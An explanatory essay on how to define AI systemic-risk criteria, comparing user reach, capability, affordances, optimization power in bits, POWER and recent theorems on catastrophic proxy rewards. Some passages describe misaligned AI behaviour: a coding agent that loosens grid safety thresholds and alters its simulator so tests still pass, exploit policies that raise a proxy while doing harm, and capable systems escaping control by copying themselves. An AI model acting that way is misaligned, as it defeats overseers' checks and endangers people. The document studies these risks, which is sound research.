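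*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting the people who interact directly with a model, for example each month. It excludes people who only read an AI-written article, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count. Counting is harder when other companies build products on a model, because a company with a million customers may appear as a single user in the developer's records. The paper therefore proposes collecting figures from those companies too. It rejects downloads and press coverage as substitutes because they measure popularity rather than use.

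Even a perfect count of users would not measure influence. Twenty engineers who let a model run a national power grid give it more influence than a million people who ask it for recipes. Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude such critical uses from their study.

### The case for measuring capability

A model's access can change quickly even if the model itself doesn't. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a 2022 essay on what a law against dangerous AI should cover, therefore leaves connection to the outside world off its list of dangerous properties. An AI system that would be dangerous with internet access should count as dangerous without it, just as dynamite is dangerous even when nobody is holding a match to it, because someone could connect the system by accident or on purpose. Keeping it offline is an insecure way to contain the danger.

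The risk of theft strengthens this argument. Sharkey and colleagues expect expensive, highly capable systems to attract thieves and to be more likely to be able to escape a developer's control by copying themselves. The company with the hacking model could quickly cancel every customer's account, but it could not recall stolen weights. A criterion that counted only authorised users would have classed the model as harmless until it was stolen.

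The comparison with dynamite works because matches are everywhere. It is much less convincing for a system that would be dangerous only if someone gave it nuclear launch codes, which is another reason to specify a standard set of affordances. A commenter on the essay also objected that dynamite has its full explosive potential when it leaves the factory, whereas a system that keeps learning can become more dangerous through contact with the world. The author replied that a system that would be dangerous with access should count as dangerous without it. That does not fully answer the objection, because access can change a system that keeps learning.

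### The case for measuring influence

A system cannot do harm without some means of affecting the world. A criterion based only on capability treats the hacking model the same in both months, so the company has less reason to keep it offline.

A criterion based on capability also misses weak systems that are widely deployed. For example, a simple model could schedule charging for two million electric cars. If a fault made it start charging them all at once, at 7 kilowatts each, demand would rise by 14 gigawatts, about the output of fourteen large nuclear reactors. That could cause a blackout across a country. The model would need to be no more capable than a timer, so no test for dangerous capabilities would flag it.

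Röttger and colleagues describe a slower kind of harm, in which a chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias has little effect in any one conversation but can shift what a society believes across millions of users. They think such harm is almost certainly happening now, but write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". That seems right for biased answers. The charging system is more dangerous because it combines reach with direct control of physical equipment.

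The main weakness of influence as a criterion is that nobody can measure a system's effects until it has had them, and by then it may be too late to prevent the damage. Access is easier to check in advance. An inspector could have counted the chargers that the model controlled and calculated how much electricity they could draw together.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend stricter scrutiny as either a system's absolute capabilities or its affordances increase. They also recommend an audit before a developer expands those affordances, and widening access in stages, for example to trusted evaluators first and the public later. Considering both capabilities and affordances is better than using one measure for every decision. The hacking model's capability should determine how securely the company stores the weights, even in the first month. Whether the company may release the model, and which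 tools the model may use, should depend on its planned access.

### When people supply the planning

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that seek power on their own, so besides advanced capabilities, it requires that they carry out plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. A risk criterion that required all three properties would leave out systems whose human users do the planning.

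If an intelligence agency directs the hacking model, its officers choose the targets, decide when to strike and when to hide, and shield the operation from detection, while the model supplies only the skill. Stuxnet, the malware used to sabotage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, could do its damage without goals or strategic judgement of its own because people had spent years gathering intelligence and planning the operation.

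An evaluator tests the model without the officers, so if the criterion requires the model itself to plan, the model will pass as safe. This is true even though Carlsmith's account could be said to cover the case, on the grounds that the officers and the model together have all three of his properties. The cyberattack route in the three state laws has a similar gap, because it covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

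Even so, it matters who does the planning. Governments can prosecute people or restrict their access, and officers who coordinate an attack leave communications that investigators may find. People can also direct only a limited number of copies. If the officers have to guide every attempt and can manage ten a day, 10,000 attempts will take them nearly three years without a day off. A system that planned its own attacks could make the same number in a few hours if it had enough copies. The ability to plan therefore matters partly because it allows more attempts. A drafter can set stricter limits for systems that can plan without exempting those that can't.

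### Hold the model fixed

Drafters can find out what a criterion measures by applying it to the same model with different levels of access. If the verdict changes, the criterion measures influence or something that contributes to it, such as affordances or reach. Otherwise, it measures capability. The hacking model can be used for this test because only its access changed after the first month.

| Criterion | Offline, ten employees | Online, 10,000 copies |
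| --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith's advanced capabilities | Met | Met |
| Absolute capability to break into a bank | Met | Met |
| EU "high-impact capabilities" | Met if it matches the most advanced models | Same verdict |
| Contextual capability to break into a bank | Not met | Met |
| EU presumption based on 10,000 business users | Not met | Met if enough EU businesses have access |
| Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage | Not met | Possibly met |

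Prepotence does not fit neatly into the table, because Critch and Krueger define it by what would happen if someone deployed the system. Whether a system counts as prepotent therefore depends on whether "deployed" means giving it to ten employees or running 10,000 copies online. A drafter who uses a word like "deployment" should specify the largest deployment the word covers.

For a system that keeps learning in use, evaluators should run the test on a saved copy and repeat it when the system has changed. It also helps to do the reverse, holding access fixed while swapping in a much weaker model. If the verdict doesn't change, as with the count of business users, the criterion measures only reach.

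The test also exposes criteria that are too vague to apply. "Able to break into a bank" can't be applied to the hacking model until someone specifies the tools and the number of attempts. Suppose the criterion allows internet access and requires at least a 50% chance of success. The model falls far short of it with ten attempts but easily meets it with 10,000 independent ones. Drafters should base the number of attempts on what a determined attacker could afford, because the number today's customers make could change as quickly as their access.

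## Measuring the strength of an optimizer in bits

Holding the model fixed shows whether a criterion measures capability or access, but the criterion still needs a named task, such as breaking into a bank. Some researchers have looked for a measure that works for any task. They treat a powerful system as a strong optimizer, meaning something that steers the world towards outcomes ranked higher in some order of preference. They measure its strength by how unlikely its results would have been without it.

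### From a ranking to a number

The best-known version comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes by the optimizer's own preferences.
2. Find the probability that the world would have reached an outcome at least as good as the actual one if the optimizer had not acted.
3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, which gives optimization power in bits.

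The optimization power of an outcome *x* is −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*, without the optimizer), so each extra bit halves that probability.

Suppose a program chooses one of eight delivery routes for a driver who would otherwise pick at random. If it chooses the second-fastest, two of the eight routes are at least as good. A random pick would do at least as well 1 time in 4, so the program scores 2 bits.

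| Result | Chance of doing at least as well without the optimizer | Optimization power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowest of eight routes | 8 in 8 | 0 bits |
| Fourth-fastest | 4 in 8 | 1 bit |
| Second-fastest | 2 in 8 | 2 bits |
| Fastest | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |
| A one-in-a-million target | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 20 bits |
| A one-in-a-trillion target | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 | about 40 bits |

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

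Yudkowsky lets people do the second step by counting outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default probability distribution throughout, so 2 bits always means a 1 in 4 chance. It also averages the score for a system whose results vary, so a program that chooses the fastest route half the time and the slowest route the other half scores 1.5 bits.

Yudkowsky hoped to do for optimization what Claude Shannon did for information, which engineers now measure in bits whether it comes from a phone call or a photograph. He offered the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and did not expect anyone to calculate exact figures for most real problems.

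### Giving credit for how much better

A ranking records which outcome is better but not by how much, so a score in bits based on a ranking can be higher for the worse of two systems. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to an optimizer and are equally likely by default. A system that always achieves the outcome worth 3 scores 0.58 bits. A system that achieves the outcome worth 0 or the one worth 4, with equal probability, scores 0.79 bits on average, although its results are worth only 2 on average.

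The obvious repair is to use utilities, which are numbers for how much the optimizer values each outcome. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An optimizer makes the same choices if someone doubles all its utilities or adds 100 to each, so the score for its strength should not change.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome. The score then depends on what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the eight routes save 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 minutes, the two fastest account for 13 of the 28 minutes, or 46%, so choosing the second-fastest route scores 1.1 bits.

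Suppose there were also a ninth route, across a collapsed bridge, that was 1,000 minutes slower than the slowest of the others and that no driver would take. The two fastest routes would then account for 2,013 of 8,028 minutes, or 25%, and the score would rise to 2.0 bits, although the program had done nothing different. The added route pushes the score back to the figure based on ranks alone, so the utilities no longer make any difference. The post instead describes this kind of distortion as pushing the score as low as one likes. In a criterion for catastrophe, the list of outcomes would include some extremely bad ones, and every score would depend on the worst one that anybody thought to add.

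John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) treats optimization as reducing the number of bits needed to describe the world. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely things, as Morse code gives the common letter "e" a single dot. Wentworth imagines a code designed for a world in which the optimizer's preferred outcomes are the likely ones. If the optimizer prefers a finished house to a pile of lumber, the house takes fewer bits to describe in this code, so building it shortens the description of the world.

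He shows that any utility function *u* has a matching code. The code assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power *u*, so the length of the outcome's description is a constant minus *u*. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing expected description length.

The equivalence is exact, but each bit saved is just one unit of utility gained, so the number of bits depends on the unit chosen for utility. The second-fastest route is 6 bits better than the slowest if utility is minutes saved, and 360 bits better if it is seconds saved. Wentworth notes that utility can be rescaled in this way, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is not a useful way to measure optimization power.

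There is also a general reason why utility-based measures disappoint. Someone designing one might reasonably ask that it meet six conditions:

- It changes smoothly when the probabilities or utilities change.
- It ignores the unit of utility.
- It ignores where the zero of utility is.
- It gives zero when expected utility stays the same.
- It rises whenever expected utility rises.
- It scores a gamble as the average of the scores of its possible results.

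Any measure that meets all six is provably expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. For the delivery program, one such measure takes the 6 minutes saved, subtracts the default average of 3.5 and divides by the 7-minute range, giving 0.36. This score is sensible, but it does not reflect how improbable the result was. The proof does not rule out that a cleverer choice of unit would give a more informative measure.

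Dropping the condition on gambles allows at least one other measure, the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give a result at least as good. This measure does not count wasted effort, but it still requires default probabilities.

### The baseline

Changing the baseline distribution (the probabilities of outcomes if the optimizer did not act) can change the score as much as changing the optimizer. If the driver knows the town and would take one of the two fastest routes half the time, the program's choice of the second-fastest scores 1 bit instead of 2. If the driver would always take one of those two, the same choice scores 0 bits.

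Yudkowsky similarly argues that people judging AI tend to give no credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. A program can therefore score many bits when measured against random noise and almost none when measured against a competent human, which is one reason people said machines were not intelligent at all.

The right baseline for an AI system in use is often unclear. If a bank switched off its AI system, it might hire people, buy a competitor's model or leave the work undone, and each possibility gives a different number of bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls working out the default distribution "the entire problem, basically", because knowing what is likely by default requires knowing which tasks are easy and which hard.

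Another commenter says the bits measure how surprised someone would be by a result if they believed that no optimizer was present. Learning how a system works makes its results less surprising without making it a weaker optimizer. This interpretation of the bits is fair, but two inspectors who know different things could still calculate different scores for the same system. A criterion that used bits would therefore have to specify the baseline instead of leaving it to the inspector.

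The number of bits also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose a program has to print the smallest whole number it can, and it prints 0. If the printer allows ten digits, there are 10 billion possible numbers, and counting them equally gives the program 33 bits. If the printer allows twenty digits, the same easy answer gets 66 bits. An analyst who lists "the grid works" and "the grid fails" as two equally likely outcomes will conclude that causing a blackout takes 1 bit. If the analyst instead lists 1,023 ways for the grid to work and one way for it to fail, all equally likely, the result is 10 bits.

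Realistic probabilities solve this part of the problem, because splitting an outcome into smaller ones doesn't change its total probability. But the measurement then depends on getting the baseline right.

Bits also add up across independent tasks. A system that hits a 1 in 4 target and a separate 1 in 8 target has hit a 1 in 32 target, so its 2 bits and 3 bits make 5. This is mathematically convenient, but it gives a million bits to an email filter that makes a million unrelated 1-bit decisions, and only about 40 to a system that achieves a single one-in-a-trillion feat. Many small decisions can matter, but nobody would call the filter the more dangerous system.

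### The same score at any cost

Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of attempts. In the locksmith example, a burglar who tried all 10,000 codes on the safe would score the same 13 bits as the locksmith, however long the search took. With unlimited time, exhaustive search always finds the best outcome, so no cleverer method can score higher.

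A participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* replied that the measure already accounts for memory and computing time, because a system that spends all its time calculating never gets a result. Exhaustive search does badly under any real deadline. A computer that tests a billion codes per second would need about 3,000 years to try every twenty-digit code, and in one day it would try fewer than one in a million.

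This reply works if the score is for a complete system, including its hardware, budget and deadline, but it does not give a score for an algorithm or a set of model weights alone. A drafter would have to specify those resources, just as they would have to specify the tools and the number of attempts for a criterion based on capability.

A risk criterion should account for the cost of an attack, because the cost affects how many people could carry it out, and therefore how likely it is. Two attacks that cause equally harmful blackouts can have the same score in bits but pose very different risks if one costs $10 and the other $10 million.

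### Two buttons and a desert

An easy environment can make a system look skilful. In an example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone faces two buttons. One creates the best world they can imagine, and the other gives them a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first seems to count as vastly more optimization power.

Most of those bits come from using a baseline that leaves out the buttons. If perfect worlds arise by chance one time in a billion, pressing the first button counts as about 30 bits of optimization. If the baseline is instead someone who presses a button at random, the chance of the perfect world is 1 in 2, so choosing it counts as only 1 bit, and the rest are due to whoever built the button. Similarly, if someone has connected an AI system to the controls of a power station, the baseline determines whether the system's score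 includes everything the connection makes possible or only the system's choice of what to do with it.

The same problem arises with a more ordinary goal. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but a measure that only counts outcomes gives the same score in both places. Using realistic probabilities helps distinguish the two. If the chance of having a taco by default is 1 in 2 in Berkeley and 1 in 1,000 in the desert, getting one scores 1 bit in Berkeley and about 10 bits in the desert.

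A hard environment can also hide skill. An expert hacking model on an offline server achieves nothing and scores close to zero, and the same might happen to one that faces excellent defences. A low score therefore does not show that a system would be harmless elsewhere. Easy goals inflate the score, since someone who most wants to watch television at home can achieve their best possible outcome every evening.

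The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection under the original post, asking how the measure distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, not as bits in any one domain. For a risk criterion, it may not matter whether a system succeeds through intelligence or money, but whoever drafts the criterion needs to know which to limit.

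### What a position allows

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quantifies how much an agent could do from its present position, something that bits of achievement don't measure. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and calls the formal version POWER.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world made up of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a value, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. To find the POWER of a state *s*, they draw a reward function *R* at random and calculate V\*(*s*), the greatest total reward that a perfect agent could collect from there. They repeat this for the whole distribution of reward functions and take the average:

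POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did not choose. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as future rewards count for more.

In their example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states chooses the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its POWER would be 9/10.

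POWER therefore comes closer to formalising influence, or at least the influence a position allows. Connecting the hacking model to the internet would increase its POWER before it had done anything. But the calculation assumes a perfect agent, so a thermostat and an expert hacker with the same connections have the same POWER. To know what a particular system will do with its position, we still have to measure its capability.

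The result also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to reach the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Rather than choose one distribution of goals, they compare each distribution with versions that swap rewards between states. A state that offers all of another state's options and more has at least as much POWER as the other in most of these versions. This supports their claim that keeping options open tends to bring power, but it doesn't give an inspector a number for a particular system. They prove their theorems only for perfect agents in finite worlds, but expect the main conclusions to hold more widely.

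*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) also criticizes POWER for not distinguishing control from luck. An agent in a state where it gets a large reward whatever it does has high POWER, even though it controls nothing. An older measure called empowerment avoids this problem. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes it as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about its later observations. An agent choosing among four switches has 2 bits of empowerment if each switch reliably leads to a different result, and none if they all lead to the same one.

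Empowerment needs no assumptions about goals, but it doesn't measure how valuable the results are. Four switches that change a phone's ringtone give 2 bits, and so do four switches that each cut the power to a different city. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* rejects empowerment as a measure of how much people have lost because empowerment doesn't show what they can still achieve by their own standards.

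Similar names and units can refer to different quantities, so drafters should check what each paper means by them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also uses bits, but to measure a person's ability to reach their possible goals. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), "optimizing power" is a setting with no unit. A value of 0 leaves the original probabilities unchanged, and a value of 10 makes the best outcome much more likely than the others. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "optimization pressure" to mean how far an agent may move away from default behaviour, which matters for its theorems about catastrophe.

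### Whether a system has a goal at all

Ranking outcomes by a system's own preferences requires knowing those preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has about a one in a billion chance of occurring, so if an observer decides afterwards that a hidden optimizer wanted exactly that sequence, the optimizer gets 30 bits. Yudkowsky accepts such an explanation only if describing the optimizer's goal and strength makes the whole description of events shorter. For a random sequence, stating the goal takes as long as listing the tosses, so adding an optimizer doesn't shorten the description.

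*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a measure of how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and chooses which way to go. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms), or about 0.28 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

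The score stays the same if someone rescales the utilities, and it is zero if the system cannot affect the goal. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions. A thermostat that correctly chooses between on and off 1,000 times could score up to 1,000 bits, while a brilliant strategist with a single yes-or-no decision could score at most 1. The measure therefore describes a propensity, and a drafter could not use it to measure capability.

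Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, argue that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are hard to calculate outside toy examples. They instead compare the probability of getting a policy by optimizing for a random reward with the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. They estimated this with a classifier trained on 10,000 small artificial worlds. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in place, which goal-directed policies did less.

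They also fine-tuned versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with feedback on every token, or on one or ten randomly chosen tokens. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell them apart, even on a second set of maths problems. Xu and Rivera call this evidence preliminary. Recognising a model's training method is also far from showing that the model has a goal, let alone a dangerous one.

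### A threshold of 10 bits

The EU AI Act, the three state laws and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set no threshold in bits of optimization power, and neither Yudkowsky nor the later researchers proposed one. The following illustration of how such a threshold would work therefore does not come from their papers.

A drafter might define a system as powerful enough to cause catastrophe if it can supply the bits needed to move from the default world to a catastrophic one. Suppose the harm is a blackout that kills more than 50 people within the next year, and engineers estimate a 1 in 1,024 chance of such a blackout without the system. Since 1,024 is 2 to the power 10, a system would have to supply 10 bits to make the blackout certain.

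The grid's operator then gives hundreds of contractors remote access to its control network, with weak passwords. Ordinary criminals can now get in, so the chance of the blackout without the AI system rises to 1 in 4, and the requirement falls to 2 bits. Suppose the system can supply 4 bits in either case, making the blackout up to 16 times as likely.

| | Before the new access | After the new access |
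| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the blackout without the system | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 4 |
| Bits needed to make it certain | 10 | 2 |
| Bits the system can supply | 4 | 4 |
| Does the system meet the criterion? | No | Yes |

The system has crossed the threshold even though nobody has changed it or given it anything. If the drafter instead fixes the requirement permanently at 10 bits, the system will still pass as safe after the new access, even though it could then make the blackout certain. Updating the requirement accounts for the danger, but an inspector would have to keep reassessing the grid as well as the AI system. The new access is the main problem, because a 1 in 4 chance of a deadly blackout would be unacceptable even without the AI system.

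Another weakness of a limit on bits is that bits measure how many times more likely a system makes the harm, not how much risk it adds. A system that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32 supplies 5 bits and adds about 3 percentage points. A system that raises it from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 supplies only 1 bit but adds 25 percentage points. The second system adds about eight times as much risk but would look far weaker when measured in bits. The template from Koessler and colleagues would rank the two correctly because it limits the percentage points that a system may add.

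The 4 bits in the example are also much easier to assume than to measure. An evaluator cannot get the figure from a chess score, because a system that is excellent at chess may be useless at attacking a grid. The evaluator would have to test the system on something close to the attack, with specified tools, time and targets, and that would already be most of the work of setting a capability threshold.

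Bits may be more useful for detecting progress before a system succeeds. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) measures how many bits of extra information a system needs to produce an acceptable answer. A stronger system needs fewer. Qin and Zhang measure the whole system, including its tools, and fix the tasks, interface and budget in advance. They can then remove one component, such as a search tool, and measure how many more bits the system needs than it did when complete.

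This method can reveal changes that a measured success rate would miss. If a system's chance of completing a task rises from 1 in 2^100 to 1 in 2^10, a tester who makes 100 attempts will probably see no successes either time. In bits, the distance to success has fallen from 100 to 10. Qin and Zhang tried the method in only five small settings, including chess moves and protein sequences, and they describe the results as exploratory. An evaluator would also need an acceptable answer to measure against, which could be hazardous to keep if the task were making a weapon. But a developer could use a falling distance as an early warning, and still base the threshold on a specific ability and the harm it could cause.

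## What theory says about when strong optimization turns catastrophic

A score in bits measures how strongly a system steers the world, but not whether stronger steering would do harm. In 2026, two groups of researchers published theorems about systems with a slightly wrong objective. Both found conditions under which pursuing that objective strongly enough leads to catastrophe.

### The designer, the proxy and the line

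In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy imagine a designer who cannot write down everything people want, and so gives an AI agent a proxy reward, an objective that only approximates those wishes. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected proxy reward.

In one of their examples, a coding agent tries to reduce outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes the tests. The outage count falls, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. The designer could fix this flaw after noticing it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

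Marklund and his co-authors define catastrophe using two reference points. The upper one is the true value of the best policy that could be chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Under their conditions, such simple behaviour is safe. The lower one is the true value that a highly capable agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective unrelated to what the designer wants. The safety line lies between them, and an agent is catastrophic if its expected true value is below the line. For example, if the upper point is 0.6, the lower point is 0.01 and the line is 0.5, an agent that achieves nothing useful still scores 0.6, which is disappointing but above the line.

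### How much information a safe objective needs

Theorem 1 gives the least information about the designer's wishes that a proxy reward must contain to keep a capable agent above the line:

bits needed ≥ (1 / *a*) × [*v* log₂(*v* / *q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*) / (1 − *q*))]

The safety line is *v*. The arbitrary-objective term, *q*, is the average true value from optimizing an arbitrary objective, plus half the standard deviation. Attainability, *a*, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible, and the formula uses the most attainable outcome. These bits measure information, not optimization power.

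Suppose *v* is 0.5, *q* is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million. The bracketed term is then 2.33 bits, so the proxy reward must contain at least about 2.3 million bits of information about the designer's wishes.

The paper explains the multiplication with a simplified case in which all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy reward has to pick out a good outcome in every group. If 1% of outcomes are safe, it takes about 2.3 bits per group to raise the chance of picking a safe one from 1% to 50%.

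Stored as a file, 2.3 million bits would take up about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. That sounds manageable, but a designer who could express wishes only by choosing the better of two answers would convey at most 1 bit per choice, and would need at least 2.3 million choices. Changing the invented inputs shows which of them matters most:

| Safety line | Arbitrary-objective term | Attainability | Least information needed |
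| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4.0 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand | 2,300 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits |

Attainability is the most important factor, and it is hard to estimate. Marklund and his co-authors argue that it is tiny in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. The designer might have to specify millions or billions of safe outcomes, because most would be unattainable. The theorem gives only the minimum information needed, so supplying that much would not guarantee safety.

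The most doubtful condition is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. Human wishes are much more regular than this. For example, the wish to keep the patients alive rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once.

Theorem 2 relaxes this condition by letting outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes within a group have the same true reward, while rewards are independent between groups. The minimum information needed then depends on the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. If grouping raised that chance from one in a million to one in a thousand, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2,300. Marklund and his co-authors think grouping is unlikely to help much, because an obstacle that makes one outcome unattainable usually makes similar outcomes unattainable too. They leave more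 realistic kinds of generalization to future work, so the theorem does not establish how much information real human wishes require.

### A little pressure helps

Theorem 3 covers an agent that optimizes less hard than it could. Its optimization pressure, λ, sets how strongly it favours a high proxy reward over staying close to its default behaviour. At zero pressure, the agent picks at random from the policies that look best to someone without information. At higher pressure, its chance of choosing a policy is proportional to exp(λ × the policy's expected proxy reward).

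Marklund and his co-authors prove that, however little information the designer supplies, there is some proxy reward and some pressure above zero at which the agent does better than the uninformed default. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires that the default policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing among them could not help. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is as likely to favour bad policies as good ones, so a small amount of pressure improves the average true reward.

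An example with invented numbers, which do not come from the paper, shows how this can go wrong. An agent has 1,000 policies that look equally good in advance:

| Kind of policy | Number | Proxy reward | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 899 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Good | 100 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Exploit | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The exploit is a policy, such as loosening the safety thresholds, that scores very well on the proxy but does great harm. At a pressure of 2, each ordinary policy has a weight of 1, each good one a weight of exp(2), or 7.4, and the exploit a weight of exp(4), or 54.6. The weights total about 1,693, so the agent chooses a good policy 44% of the time and the exploit 3% of the time.

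| Pressure | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.56 | −0.34 |

True value is highest at a pressure of about 2 and falls below its starting level just before 3. If the catastrophe line is zero, average true value crosses it at a pressure of about 4.2, which is the danger point. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who monitored only the proxy would see steady improvement.

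### The danger point moves

Now suppose some of the ordinary policies are exploits too, while the total stays at 1,000 and the number of good policies stays at 100.

| Exploit policies | Pressure above which the agent does worse than its default | Danger point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | 2.97 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 50 | Any pressure above 0 | 1.1 |

With eleven or more exploits, any optimization pressure makes the average worse. This is consistent with Goldilocks' Law, which guarantees only that a helpful proxy exists.

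New exploits can appear without any change to the model. If an operator connects the agent to a payment system, nine previously harmless policies might become ways to raise the proxy reward by doing harm. At a pressure of 2.5, the agent's average true value would drop from 0.38 to −0.14. A developer who tested the agent before then would have found no problem at that pressure.

Making exploits rarer raises the danger point slowly. If one policy in a million is an exploit and one in ten is still good, the danger point is about 11. That is less than three times the danger point in the original example, where exploits were a thousand times more common.

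Like utilities, proxy rewards have no natural unit. Doubling all of them lowers the danger point from 4.2 to 2.1 without making the agent more dangerous. A limit on optimization pressure would therefore need a fixed scale for the proxy.

### An objective that is wrong in one place

A developer might hope to catch a bad proxy by comparing it with human values before deployment. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* shows that even a very strict comparison may not be enough. The paper defines an optimizer by what happens as its optimizing power, *k*, increases:

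- At zero power, the probabilities of different states of the world do not change.
- The expected value of the target never falls as power rises.
- As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states that score close to the maximum on the target.

The exponential rule from the 1,000-policy example meets these requirements, with *k* in place of λ. A proxy is catastrophic if, for every optimizer that meets them and every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability, human value approaches its lowest possible level as power grows without limit. A proxy is partly catastrophic if average human value instead falls to or below some chosen level.

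The paper's simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the worst setting makes two trains crash. A proxy can match the first three values and still be catastrophic if it gives the crash a 1, because an agent that maximizes the proxy will choose the crash.

When people rate no state as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. A test of the proxy must therefore rule out every disagreement, however many states there are. A system with twenty on/off switches has 1,048,576 states, so a proxy could match people's ratings on more than 99.9999% of them and still rank a crash highest.

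The result is less severe when people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then underrate all of those states as well as overrate a terrible one. If people consider 100 of 1,000 states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must misrate at least 101 of the 1,000 states, or 10.1%. This version of the result assumes that people assign at least three different values across the states.

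In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. Suppose a proxy passes if it differs from human value by more than a small tolerance in only a tiny share of sampled states. A catastrophic proxy can still pass if it has a spike at the worst state, thin enough that the samples almost never hit it. The theorem holds for any tolerance and any share above zero.

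A proxy can also fail by including everything people value but giving it the wrong weights. Neth had objected that an earlier model of this problem considered only proxies that left out something people cared about, so *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* also covers proxies that leave nothing out. In its example, a restaurant agent's proxy counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The agent might still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely, because serving any fewer would lower its score. A compromise is efficient when improving any one thing people value would make another worse. Optimizing this kind of proxy can push human value down to a given level exactly when people rate some efficient compromise that low.

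These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. The paper acknowledges this and predicts that the most natural proxies will be well aligned if the test is strong. Estimating the chance of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy.

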